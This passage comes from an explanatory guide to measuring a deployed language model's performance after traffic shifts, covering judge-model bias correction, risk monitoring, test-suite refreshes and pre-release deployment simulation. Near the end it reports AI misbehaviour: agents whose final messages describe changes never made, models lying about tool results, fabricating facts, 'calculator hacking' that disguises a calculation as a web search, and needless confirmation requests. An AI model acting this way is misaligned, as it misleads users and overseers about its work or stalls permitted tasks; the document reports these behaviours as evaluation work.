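Lin and colleagues raise a more general objection that also applies to reweighting. An estimator can adjust only for differences that appear in its input data. Those data may not include who wrote a request, and converting the request's text into numbers may lose information. If a missing factor affects failures and has become more common, the estimate will be wrong. Economists call this omitted variable bias.

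Suppose the 30 contract items consist of 20 about notice periods, of which the assistant passes 15, and 10 about liability clauses, of which it passes 3. In new traffic, two-thirds of contract questions concern liability clauses. The contract pass rate is then 45% and the overall pass rate 78.5%, but a team that weights only by task type still reports 83%.

Lin and colleagues give a bound on this kind of error:

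worst-case loss = adjusted estimate + ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν

The data determine two of the terms. σ measures how much the results vary after accounting for the observed variables, and ν² measures how uneven the weights are. For a reweighted suite, ν² is the number of items divided by the effective sample size. For the support assistant, σ is 0.28 and ν is 1.21. The other three terms describe the missing variable. C_Y is how much it would improve predictions of failure, C_D is how much it would change the weights, and ρ is how closely these two effects go together. In the liability example, their product is 0.13. The bound then adds 0.13 × 0.28 × 1.21, or about 4.5 points, to the failure rate, which matches the team's error.

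However, the team can calculate 0.13 only if it already knows about the liability clauses. The paper's main experiment has the same limitation. The researchers used GPT-4.1's results on MATH, a set of competition problems, to predict its performance on altered versions of those problems. The standard adjusted estimates were too optimistic, especially for alterations that changed a problem's logic rather than details such as its numbers. Assuming a larger effect from missing variables brought the bound into line with the true performance, but they needed the correct answers to measure that effect.

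When a team has no correct answers, they suggest hiding a variable it does have and measuring how much the estimate changes. If the support assistant's team ignored task type, its estimate would stay at 90%, an error of seven points, which corresponds to a product of 0.23. If some unknown variable were as influential as task type, the bound would put the overall pass rate as low as 75%. Both this figure and the reweighted estimate of 83% breach the one-point tolerance, but the worst-case drop from 90% is about twice as large. To measure the actual drop, a person or a program has to grade new answers.

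### Grading with a judge model

A judge model can grade thousands of live answers cheaply, but its mistakes bias the score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe the bias with two numbers. The judge's sensitivity, q₁, is the share of correct answers that it accepts, and its specificity, q₀, is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If the true pass rate is θ, then on average:

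judged pass rate = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

In their running example, the judge rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones. It would score the support assistant at 84% when its true rate is 90%, and at 79.8% when its true rate is 83%, so a seven-point drop would look like a drop of about four points. Below a true rate of 75%, the judge would overestimate the assistant's performance instead of underestimating it.

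To correct the bias, people grade a sample of answers that the judge has also graded, and the team uses this sample to estimate q₁ and q₀. Then:

corrected pass rate = (judged pass rate + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For the new traffic, this gives (0.798 − 0.3)/0.6 = 83%. The earlier correction for a classifier that mislabels task types uses the same algebra.

The correction makes the estimate noisier because it divides every sampling error by 0.6. Suppose the judge grades 1,000 live answers, and people have graded 100 correct and 100 wrong answers to measure its error rates. The corrected pass rate has a standard error of 4.8 points. If people instead graded 200 random live answers and the team ignored the judge, the standard error would be 2.7 points. Lee and colleagues recommend choosing the mix of correct and wrong answers to suit the judge's errors, but in this example that lowers the corrected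 rate's standard error only to about 4.4 points.

At a true pass rate of 83%, and with unlimited judge grades, a judge must grade about 90% of both correct and wrong answers accurately to beat spending the same human effort on direct grading. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. None was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. Chatbot Arena votes are partly a matter of taste, and a judge should be more accurate when it can check a billing answer against the customer's invoice.

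Old human grades can still be useful after a shift if the team applies them through the formula with q₁ and q₀, which doesn't assume that the pass rate stayed the same. Adding the old average gap between human and judged pass rates to the new judged rate can give the wrong answer. In the example, the gap was 6 points before the shift (90% against 84%), so adding it now would give 85.8% instead of the correct 83%.

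The formula assumes that the judge's error rates stayed the same, which may not be true when the task mix changes. Suppose the judge rejects 80% of wrong billing and troubleshooting answers but only 40% of wrong contract answers. Contract questions now account for 12 of every 17 failures, up from 4 of every 10, so the judge misses a larger share of all failures. A correction based on the old average would give about 87% and hide more than half of the drop. The team can avoid this by estimating the error rates separately for each task, which takes more human grades.

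Judges also tend to miss errors in areas where the underlying models are weak. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, inserted errors into good answers and asked Gemini 3 Flash to improve them, with and without a hint about the error. They then asked it to choose between corrected and uncorrected answers written by a smaller model. It preferred the corrected answer in 88% of cases where it had fixed the error without the hint, but in only 72% of cases where it had needed the hint. If the support assistant misreads a liability clause, a judge built on the same model may misread it too. The sample for human grading should therefore be random rather than limited to answers the judge rated as doubtful.

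### Grading with people

Human grades of recent answers are the most direct evidence of lower performance, and confirming a large drop doesn't take many. If the old pass rate is well established at 90%, about 170 graded answers give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 83% at the 5% significance level. Detecting a fall to 89.3% would take about 14,700.

The team can estimate the pass rate more precisely with the same number of grades by grading more answers from the tasks where results vary most. With 200 grades, it might choose 54 billing, 55 troubleshooting and 91 contract answers and combine the three pass rates using the current task shares. The standard error would be 2.3 points instead of 2.7. Two people should grade some of the same answers, because these calculations don't account for disagreement between graders about what counts as correct.

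If people grade a few answers every day, the team needs an alarm rule that allows for repeated checks, such as the one Podkopaev and Ramdas provide. The team first uses the old graded data to calculate an upper bound on the old failure rate. As new grades arrive, it updates a lower bound on the average failure rate since monitoring began, using a confidence bound that stays valid however often the team checks it. The alarm goes off when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than the tolerance.

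### Prediction-powered risk monitoring

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, add a judge to this rule. In each round, people grade a few answers, and the judge grades both those answers and many others. The estimated failure rate for the round is

H + η(J − J′),

where H is the human failure rate on the small set, J is the judge's failure rate on the large set, J′ is the judge's failure rate on the small set, and η sets how far to rely on the judge. Suppose η is 1, people find failures in 16% of 100 answers, and the judge finds 19% in the same 100 and 20% in 1,500 others. The estimate is 16 + 20 − 19 = 17%. Because both sets come from the same traffic, the judge's bias cancels on average, however bad the judge is. A good judge makes the estimate more precise.

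The method needs at least one human grade in every round and a loss with a fixed range, such as pass or fail. The answers in each round must be independent draws from that round's traffic, and η may depend only on earlier rounds. The method assumes nothing about the judge's accuracy or the kind of shift. If the average failure rate never exceeds the limit, the chance that the monitor ever raises an alarm is at most a level the team sets.

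In the language-model experiment, the researchers monitored a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, as it answered questions from benchmarks on general knowledge, medicine and common sense. Each round had one question with a known answer and 15 without. From round 200, they introduced harder questions, chosen because a larger model had failed them. The true average failure rate passed the limit at round 280. The monitor raised its alarm at about round 500, compared with about round 530 when it used only the questions with known answers.

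A stronger judge raised the alarm earlier. With η adjusted automatically, the alarm came on average at round 509 with a 3-billion-parameter judge and at round 450 with GPT-4.1. In separate runs without a harmful shift, the false-alarm rate stayed below its 15% target throughout. That target is fairly lenient, and a stricter one would delay the alarms.

The judge therefore cut about 30 rounds from a delay of 250 in the main comparison, a useful but modest gain. Still, the guarantee depended on the human grades. In a similar experiment on images, a monitor that used no labels never raised an alarm, while the prediction-powered monitor raised one about 160 rounds after the failure rate crossed the limit.

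The method tracks the average failure rate since monitoring began, so the longer it has run, the more slowly it detects a sudden rise. Suppose the support assistant fails 10% of requests for a year and then suddenly starts failing 17%. If the team tolerates a one-point increase, the average takes 61 days to cross 11%, even with perfect measurement. If monitoring had started only 30 days before the change, it would take five days. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every time point and raising an alarm when any of the tests raises one. This catches sudden changes sooner, but a false alarm will eventually occur, so the team has to plan for an average time between false alarms instead.

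### Ratings, retries and complaints

Customers also supply evidence for free, through ratings, repeated questions and complaints, but those who respond are not a random sample. Suppose 2% of satisfied customers and 10% of dissatisfied ones rate the support assistant. If the true pass rate fell from 90% to 83%, the share of positive ratings would fall from 64% to 49%, a drop of 15 points instead of seven. Ratings would also fall if a redesigned page made complaining easier, even if the answers stayed the same.

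*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) corrects for part of the selection bias in user ratings by calculating the positive share within each topic and weighting it by the topic's share of all traffic, rather than its share of the ratings. Within a topic, unhappy customers still respond more often, so the model also uses rough estimates of the response rates. In simulations on a public dataset, the raw average of the ratings was off by 25 to 43 points, depending on the strength of the bias. The model's error was 4 to 13 points with the estimated response rates and 22 to 33 points in versions without them. Even the corrected figure is less accurate than a few hundred human grades, but it can show which topics to examine.

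A change in the mix of tasks can change ratings even if performance stays the same. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on a chatbot in production, found that the ratio of positive to negative ratings varied widely between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. Users also tended to skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asked a clarifying question and to give it for the concrete answer that followed. Many gave it at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. Judged by thumbs-up ratings, a support assistant that rightly asks which contract a customer means could look worse than one that guesses.

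Retries are also ambiguous. A customer who asks again may have received a wrong answer or may have worded the first question badly, and a customer who leaves after one message may be satisfied or may have given up and phoned. The team can have people read a sample of conversations with retries and a sample that ended after one message, and count the real failures in each. The team has to repeat the count after a shift, since contract customers may retry for different reasons than billing customers.

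Written complaints are more informative because users often explain what went wrong. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took 1,000 complaints and corrections from real conversations and asked models to improve the answers. A large model resolved the issue in 89% of cases with the feedback and 70% without it, while a small model resolved 53% and 26%. These figures are rough because the judge used to determine whether each issue was resolved agreed with human graders on real conversations only slightly more than chance would predict (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement).

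When only the version written with feedback resolved the issue, a judge that compared the two versions without seeing the feedback preferred that one 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. Complaints can therefore point to failures that a judge misses. They also need sorting, because a model classed only about 48% of the feedback as relevant to everyone who might ask the same question. The rest was personal, like a request for a vegan version of a pasta recipe from someone who hadn't mentioned being vegan.

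Complaints about the support assistant are a good way to choose which answers staff read, and a cluster of complaints about liability clauses could reveal a missing variable that reweighting would not reveal. The team should not add answers chosen this way to the random sample it uses to estimate the pass rate, because they fail far more often than the rest.

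## Refreshing the test suite from live traffic

Reweighting works only for tasks that the suite already covers, and counting old items three times makes the estimate noisy. After a confirmed drop, a team therefore needs new test items from recent requests. To refresh the suite, the team usually samples recent traffic, removes near-duplicates, strips out private data, writes reference answers, checks the graders against human judgments, and releases the result as a numbered version.

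Three papers from 2026 describe such a cycle in detail, each under different constraints. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) draws tests from about 100,000 monthly queries at T-Tech, which runs its own language models for more than 200 internal applications. Levit and colleagues at Microsoft built ProxyDrift for products where staff generally may not read users' requests. *REALCLAWBENCH* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns logged sessions with OpenClaw, an agent that edits files and runs commands, into tasks that a program can score.

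### Sampling templated traffic

Most of T-Tech's requests come from templates, which are prompts into which an application inserts a new name, number or document. A random sample keeps the proportions of the traffic but contains many near-copies, which add little information. A method that always picks the request least like those already chosen avoids the copies, but it fills the suite with oddities. Tsymboi and colleagues look for a compromise:

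1. Mask the parts of each request that vary, such as numbers, identifiers and long strings.
2. Group requests whose masked text is nearly identical. Each group is a template.
3. Give each template a number of test items proportional to the square root of its number of requests.
4. Within each template, choose items whose varying parts differ as much as possible.

Suppose the support assistant received 9,100 requests from three templates, and the team wants 130 test items.

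| Template | Requests | Share of traffic | Items | Share of suite | Requests per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice query from a client's script | 8,100 | 89% | 90 | 69% | 90 |
| Router fault form | 900 | 10% | 30 | 23% | 30 |
| Contract renewal form | 100 | 1% | 10 | 8% | 10 |

A random sample of 130 requests would include only one or two renewal forms, so the square-root rule lets the team test a rare template much more thoroughly. However, it also distorts the average. If the assistant passes 95%, 90% and 60% of the tests for the three templates, the plain average over the suite is 91.2%, but the pass rate on the traffic is 94.1%. If the team stores the request counts, it can recover the traffic pass rate through importance weighting, with each test case weighted in proportion to √c, where c is the number of requests for its template.

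Tsymboi and colleagues compared their sampler with others on the variety of the prompts and on their Jensen–Shannon distance from production.

| Sampling method | Variety of prompts | Distance by service | Distance by prompt length | Distance by task type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.653 | 0.001 | 0.083 | 0.000 |
| Most different first | 0.944 | 0.683 | 0.295 | 0.019 |
| Template-aware | 0.953 | 0.281 | 0.098 | 0.015 |

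They conclude that theirs is the only method that improves coverage "without sacrificing representativeness". That is fair for task types, but not for services, the internal applications that send the requests. The distance for services is 0.281, compared with 0.001 for a random sample. Even the support assistant's harmful move to 40/30/30 has a distance of only 0.229. The imbalance would be harmless if the model did equally well for every service, but that seems unlikely with more than 200 of them. Weighting the items by √c should remove most of the imbalance.

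### When staff cannot read the requests

At Microsoft, a language model inside the protected environment describes each session along the 21 dimensions mentioned earlier, and only these descriptions leave the environment. The team compares the descriptions of production traffic with those of its test set, then writes artificial requests to fill the gaps in the test set.

Because a raw distance is hard to interpret, Levit and colleagues convert it into an alignment score for each dimension:

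alignment = 1 − d / d₀, or 0 if that is negative

Here d is the Jensen–Shannon distance between production and the test set, and d₀ is the average distance after randomly shuffling the test set's shares among the categories. A score of 1 means the shares are identical, and 0 means the test set is no closer to production than the average reshuffle. They call a score below one-third "bad" and a score of at least two-thirds "good".

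For the support assistant, with a 60/30/10 suite and 40/30/30 traffic, d is 0.229 and d₀ is 0.279, so the alignment is only 0.18. If the traffic had moved to 58/30/12, the alignment would be 0.91. The formula is misleading when production traffic is evenly split, because shuffling then leaves the distance unchanged. A 34/33/33 suite would score 0 against traffic split into exact thirds, even though it nearly matches that traffic. A team should therefore also look at the raw distance.

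The overall score is a weighted average over the dimensions. Experts set the weights, because a change in what users want usually matters more than a change in formality. The system then reduces the weight of any dimension that mostly repeats another. For example, if the number of words in a request were fully predictable from the number of characters, the word count would keep a fifth of its weight.

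To generate new test requests, the simplest approach is to draw a value for each dimension separately, but this produces implausible combinations, such as a legal document in a casual tone. ProxyDrift uses a Chow–Liu tree, a method from 1968 that preserves the strongest links between dimensions:

1. For every pair of dimensions, calculate the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one helps to predict the other.
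2. Choose the 20 links that connect all 21 dimensions without a loop and have the highest total mutual information.
3. Start with the dimension that has the most links and draw a value according to its shares in production. Then move along the tree, drawing each value according to how often it occurs together with the previous one.
4. Have a language model write a request that fits the finished description.

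Where two values have rarely occurred together, the sampler relies more on the overall shares, so a few odd sessions don't create a false pattern. But a tree can't represent every combination. If the support assistant's tree linked task type to both customer type and language, it would treat customer type and language as unrelated within each task. The sampler could then produce too few contract questions from German business customers, even if the totals for contract questions, German requests and business customers were each correct.

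Levit and colleagues tested the method on requests to create Excel files, using production traffic from 2 to 8 April 2026. The existing hand-curated test set had an overall alignment of 0.284. A set of about 1,000 descriptions drawn one dimension at a time scored 0.897, and a set drawn with the tree scored 0.917. The hand-curated set's low score is the most informative of the three, because the other two sets were almost guaranteed to score high. Both samplers copy production's shares for each dimension, and the score checks each dimension separately. It doesn't measure whether the combinations are realistic, which is the reason for using a tree.

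On a five-point scale, a judge model's average rating for accuracy fell from 4.29 on the hand-curated test set to 3.71 on the synthetic one, and reliability fell from 3.85 to 3.44. The researchers conclude that the old set had inflated the scores. That is plausible, but the synthetic requests might also be harder for reasons unrelated to users. Comparing these scores with ratings of real sessions would help settle the question. Microsoft has some real sessions that its researchers are allowed to read, because users submitted them with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

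The researchers also checked whether requests generated from a description would be given the same description by the classifier. A language model wrote three requests from each of 450 descriptions, and the classifier then described those requests. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average difference between the original and new descriptions was 0.282 (the paper's text also gives 0.291). It fell to 0.158 after the researchers dropped dimensions that the models kept confusing, merged similar values and rewrote the definitions. They used the same 450 descriptions before and after these changes, so the improvement might be smaller on new ones. A small difference also shows only that the language model and the classifier agree. If both misread "terminate" as a technical fault when it means the end of a contract, the descriptions would still match.

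In a final test, another language model tried to distinguish 100 synthetic requests from 100 human ones. It was right 54% of the time, close to chance, mainly because it labelled nearly everything human. With hints, it reached 65%, recognising human requests by their typos, mixed languages and unstated context. Typos can lower a model's accuracy considerably, so a synthetic suite without them may be too easy.

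### From 76,155 sessions to 281 tasks

Lv and colleagues can read their logs, which come from employees of the organisation that runs this deployment of OpenClaw. But an agent's task depends on its surroundings, so a request like "Fix the failing test" can't be reused without the files. For each task, they rebuild the workspace, rewrite the request so that it stands alone, and write a program that checks the result. They also replace private names, paths and accounts. People review every task for privacy and reject those they can't make safe without changing the meaning.

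| Stage | Main period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with tools | 76,155 | 11,638 |
| After removing automatic messages | 40,713 | 3,505 |
| Clear requests without secrets or duplicates | 6,995 | 606 |
| Results that a program could check | 5,260 | 512 |
| Final tasks | 281 | 34 |

About one session in 270 became a task in the main period, and one in 340 in the later period. A random sample of 281 sessions would be large enough to measure a 60% pass rate with a standard error of about three points. The main problem is that these sessions are not a random sample, because the reasons for removing a session can be related to how hard it is. The filters remove tasks that need subjective judgement and many that depend on private services, passwords or a graphical interface. They also remove failed or unclear sessions that left no result to check.

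To see whether the filters had distorted the sample, the researchers compared the final tasks with the 76,155 sessions by task type, number of user turns, tools available and number of tool calls. The Jensen–Shannon divergences were between 0.023 and 0.045 bits. The researchers overstate this result when they conclude that filtering preserved the observable shape of the traffic. For comparison, the support assistant's harmful shift to 40/30/30 produced a divergence of only 0.052 bits. A random sample of 281 tasks across five task types would typically diverge from its source by about 0.003 bits, but the final tasks diverged by 0.029 bits on task type. Some of the difference is deliberate, because the researchers guaranteed rare categories a minimum number of tasks.

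In its comparison with other benchmarks, RealClawBench reports a larger divergence between the same 281 tasks and the 76,155 sessions, presumably because the categories are different. The divergence is 0.146 bits, and 27% of the tasks would have to change category to match the traffic. Even so, RealClawBench is much closer to OpenClaw's traffic than the alternatives. SWE-bench, a well-known set of coding tasks from public projects, has a divergence of 0.615 bits. RealClawBench is clearly a better public test for this kind of agent, but a company shouldn't read its average score as the success rate that employees experience.

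The later period shows that the procedure can be repeated, but its 34 tasks are too few to rank models. Claude Opus 4.7 led GPT-5.5 by 0.8 points on the 281 tasks and trailed it by 9.8 points on the 34 later tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 12th place to 5th. With 34 tasks, the standard error of a single model's pass rate is about eight points, so these differences are weak evidence that the work itself had changed.

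Each release comes with a card that records the log period, the number of sessions left after each filter, the sampling weights and the privacy review. The support assistant's team would benefit from doing the same, because the session counts let later readers work out what is missing from the suite.

### Distances and divergences

The closeness figures in these papers can't be compared directly. Levit and colleagues report alignment scores based on the distance, where higher is better, while Lv and colleagues report the divergence, which is the square of the distance. The largest divergence Lv and colleagues report for the four features, 0.0448 bits, corresponds to a distance of 0.212. Comparing 0.0448 with T-Tech's 0.281 would make one suite seem six times as close to its traffic as the other.

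Tsymboi and colleagues call T-Tech's figures distances, but they look more like divergences. A random sample always differs a little from its source, and it would typically have to contain more than 90% of the 100,000 queries for its distance by task type to round to 0.000. If the figures are divergences, the distance by service is at least 0.53 rather than 0.281, and the sample is even less representative of the services.

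Even on a common scale, the figures depend on the categories, so a team can compare its refreshes only if it keeps the same formula and category list.

### Reference answers and graders

Logged requests come without correct answers, so T-Tech has a language model, Kimi-K2.5, draft them for classification and for extracting information from text, which together account for about 63% of its traffic. Annotators then check the drafts. They accepted 97.7% of the classification answers unchanged, but only 85.2% of the extraction answers. Without this check, errors in the answer key could have lowered a perfect model's extraction score by up to 15 points.

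Some companies can take reference answers from what happened after a request. Jain explains in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that the maker of the coding tool Cursor builds a test suite from its own engineers' sessions. Software traces finished code back to the request that produced it, so each test has both a question and a solution. Cursor refreshes the suite every few months, and the size of the tasks has roughly doubled since the first version. The method probably misses requests that went so badly that the engineer gave up, because those leave no finished code. The support assistant's team would introduce the same bias if it took reference answers only from cases that staff had marked as solved.

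Open-ended answers need a judge model, and T-Tech found that one method of judging did not suit every task. Its first judge compared two answers side by side and chose the better one. Its agreement with annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.62. The researchers then separated the tasks:

| Task | Original judge | New method | Kappa before | Kappa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification and extraction | Picks the better answer | Compares the answer with a reference | 0.63 | 0.88 |
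| Summaries | Picks the better answer | Picks the better answer with a checklist as guidance | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Writing new content | Picks the better answer | Grades every item on a checklist, then gives a verdict | 0.49 | 0.79 |

The average rose to 0.85, partly because the question changed for some tasks. For classification and extraction, annotators and the judge now decide whether an answer is correct, which is easier to agree on than which of two answers is better. For summaries and new content, where the question stayed the same, the average rose from 0.57 to 0.72. Those figures come from the best of four methods for each task, which tends to make them slightly too high. Choosing the method by task still seems right, because grading every checklist item helped with new content but lowered agreement on summaries.

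A judge also needs a record of what the system did. Lv and colleagues compared the verdicts of two judge models with human verdicts on all 281 tasks. The judge given only the agent's final message matched the human verdicts in 32% of cases, while the one also given the tool records and the results of automatic checks matched them in 82%. An agent's final message can describe a change that the agent never made. If the support assistant can update a customer's address, the judge needs the account record as well as the reply.

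Graders can be too strict when a request leaves out details. For *Benchmark Factory* (2026), experts reviewed 58 automatic verdicts on tasks built from real code changes and rated 40 correct, 13 arguable and 5 wrong. In all five wrong verdicts, the grader failed an agent for not matching details, such as particular values, that were in the original solution but not in the task description. Real requests are often vague, so a team that removes every vague one makes its suite less realistic. Jain reports that Cursor keeps its task descriptions short and uses agents to grade the solutions. The support assistant's grading rules could accept any answer that fits the request, as well as a sensible question about what is missing.

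### Keeping only what is easy to grade

Guides for benchmark builders often recommend excluding tasks that are hard to grade, which makes scores more reliable but the suite unrepresentative. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), for example, recommends tasks that a program can check almost without error and advises rejecting any with subjective grading. At T-Tech, only about a third of sampled queries passed the procedure for building tests of precise instructions. In another test, of whether the model calls software tools correctly, annotators dropped 28% of the examples because they couldn't agree on acceptable answers or because the answer was entirely free text. Where free text is only part of a tool call, the test checks that the model wrote something but not whether it is right.

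Comparing task shares may not reveal that a test suite has become too easy. Suppose half of the support assistant's contract questions have one clear answer, and the assistant passes 75% of those but only 45% of the rest, so its true pass rate on contract questions is 60%. If the team keeps only the clear questions but still gives contracts 30% of the suite, the divergence between the suite's task mix and the traffic's is zero, but the overall score is 87.5% instead of 83%.

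Models may do better on automatically gradable tasks because developers train on them. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that any such task can also be used for training, and that developers train models extensively in this way. To avoid overestimating real-world performance, testers would have to make their tasks more realistic than the ones developers train on. Automatic grading can also miss qualities that users need. METR's *Research Update* (2025) found that, on 18 real tasks from two open-source projects, agents often wrote working code that people couldn't easily use as it was because it lacked tests, was poorly formatted or was of low general quality.

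A team can check for this bias by comparing the items it kept with those it removed. *RealSWE* (2026) reduced a set of 1,229 coding tasks to 381 and compared the kept and removed tasks by success rate, size of the code change and source project. The kept tasks were not easier, smaller or concentrated in particular projects. When a program can't grade the removed items, people have to grade a sample. If the support assistant's staff graded 50 of the removed contract questions, the standard error would be about seven points, small enough to reveal a gap between 75% and 45%. The team could then keep those questions in a separate part of the suite that people grade.

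### Adding only failures

If a team adds only failures from live traffic to its test suite, the score will fall even when the system and the traffic stay the same. Teams are tempted to do this because someone has already found the failures and they show what needs fixing. Suppose the support assistant passes 270 of 300 items, and the team adds 50 requests that it recently got wrong. The score falls from 90% to 77%.

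The new items also bias comparisons between models. A new model that is no better overall will make different mistakes. If it passes 270 of the original items, as the old model did, and half of the 50 new ones, it scores 84%. That is seven points higher than the old model's score, but customers would see no improvement.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used one model at a time to identify easy items, removed those items, and tested 18 models on the rest. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models had scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%. The models' ranking depended heavily on which model did the filtering, and scores tended to fall most for models built on the filtering model. Human annotators also disagreed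 on an unusually large share of the remaining items. Some of an assistant's "failures" will likewise be questions with a doubtful reference answer, so a person should check each one before it enters the suite.

Failures belong in a separate regression suite, which shows whether old mistakes have come back. Anthropic describes a product team that keeps one suite for measuring quality and another for regression testing. The quality suite should come from a random sample of live traffic, including successes. Removing items that every model passes lowers the score, just as adding failures does. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, requires new runs after such a change.

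### Leakage into training data

If a company uses the same logs for testing and training, a model can learn the test items. T-Tech faces this risk because in-house requests make up about a fifth of its general training data. Tsymboi and colleagues hold the test items out of that data and remove exact and template-level copies. For near-copies they use MinHash, a fast method for finding texts that share many word sequences, though reworded copies can still get through.

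T-Tech also trained a version of its model without internal data. That version scored 66.8 on the in-house comparison test, while the version with internal data scored 69.6. The two scored similarly on the other tests. The higher score may mean that the model had learned the company's kind of work, as intended, or that it had seen training examples very similar to the test items. The company could check by testing both versions on templates that first appeared after it had collected the training data. If the gap disappeared, leakage would be the more likely explanation.

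Models are less likely to have memorized a private suite than a public one. Jain notes that OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified after it found that leading models could reproduce solutions from memory. But a private suite also leaks if the company sends test items to a provider that trains on customers' data. As with the OOD sets, each template or client should be used only for testing or only for training. The support assistant's team should keep that assignment through later refreshes, or a test item from spring could become a training example in autumn.

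### Losing rare but severe cases

A random sample will usually miss a request that is rare but dangerous to get wrong. Suppose one customer in 10,000 asks the support assistant to cancel a line that a medical alarm depends on. A refreshed suite of 300 requests has a 3% chance of containing such a request. If one is included, the next refresh will probably remove it.

Other steps in the cycle make the loss more likely. Privacy reviewers may reject severe cases more often than ordinary ones, because severe cases tend to include health details or other facts that can't be changed without changing the problem. In ProxyDrift's round trip, rare emotions such as uncertainty tended to come back as "neutral", so a synthetic suite could lose messages from worried customers while keeping the right number of billing questions. Square-root sampling helps with rare templates, but an urgent request in a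 customer's own words may not fit any template.

The team should therefore keep severe cases in a separate set, where a refresh can add cases but not replace them at random. Staff who handle emergencies and complaints can write many of the items, and the team can find real examples by searching all the logs rather than a sample. The set should have its own pass mark, because these cases would barely affect the overall score at their true share of traffic. It also needs to be fairly large, because the assistant could pass 100 out of 100 medical-alarm items and still have a true failure rate of about 3% on such requests.

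## Replaying recent traffic through a new model before release

A refreshed suite holds a few hundred requests with reference answers. Before releasing a new model, a team can also replay recent traffic by giving the model real past conversations and studying its answers. Replay doesn't need reference answers if the team only wants to count particular faults, such as replies that falsely state an address was changed. Replay can therefore cover far more requests than the suite.

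Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, explain how OpenAI does this for ChatGPT. They call the method Deployment Simulation, and it works in five steps:

1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message, and delete the rest. The researchers call this opening a prefix.
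2. Have the new model write the next answer, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Run an automated audit of the new answers to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Add any such kinds to the list, then freeze the grading instructions for every kind on it. The share of answers that a grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real traffic. Check whether the list missed anything important, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the forecasts were.

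Suppose a customer asked the support assistant about a bill, got an answer, and then asked how to end a contract. In the replay, the new model receives the old model's answer about the bill and writes its own answer about the contract. The replay ends there, so it doesn't include how the customer would have reacted. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns of conversation did not noticeably improve OpenAI's forecasts.

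### The test on four releases

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. They forecast rates of misbehaviour for three of them (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), each from conversations with an earlier model. For GPT-5.4, they tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment, and nine concern the model's conduct, such as inventing facts or lying about what its tools returned. GPT-5 graded the answers.

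The sample of OpenAI's traffic leaves out business customers, programmers who use the API, conversations with attached files, and users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers preregistered their forecasts and statistical tests, meaning they recorded them publicly before seeing the results. They filed the first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, they improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the April forecasts, which are therefore blind but not strictly pre-release.

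### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared how well replay and OpenAI's "challenging prompts" (real requests that had made earlier models misbehave) predicted changes in the rates of nine kinds of harmful content over the three releases. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the challenging prompts did so in seven.

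Three of the six wrong predictions from the hard prompts concern extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so those prompts predicted no change. Replay got all three cases right, but the simulated rates were only about one or two per 100,000 answers, so each success seems to depend on one or two flagged answers. In the other ten cases, replay was right nine times and the hard prompts seven times.

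Before release, a team has only the forecasts, so it could not have picked out those 13 cases. In 12 of the 27 comparisons, replay predicted a change of at least 1.5×. The actual rate moved in the predicted direction in ten of those, and by at least 1.5× in seven. A forecast of a large change is therefore a good reason to investigate, but the actual change may be small.

Replay can also forecast the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5×, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be 15 or 6.7. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in flagged answers per 100,000.

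| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. The rate of this behavior more than tripled from GPT-5.2's level. It was 21 times the forecast, which had implied that the problem would almost disappear.

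The main preregistered test compared replay with the simple forecast that every rate would stay the same. Replay did better for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). The score measures how surprising the real counts would be if the forecast were right, so errors on common behaviours count most. Replay's better forecast for lying about tools almost offset its worse one for fabricated facts, but its error on calculator hacking left its average slightly worse than the simple forecast's.

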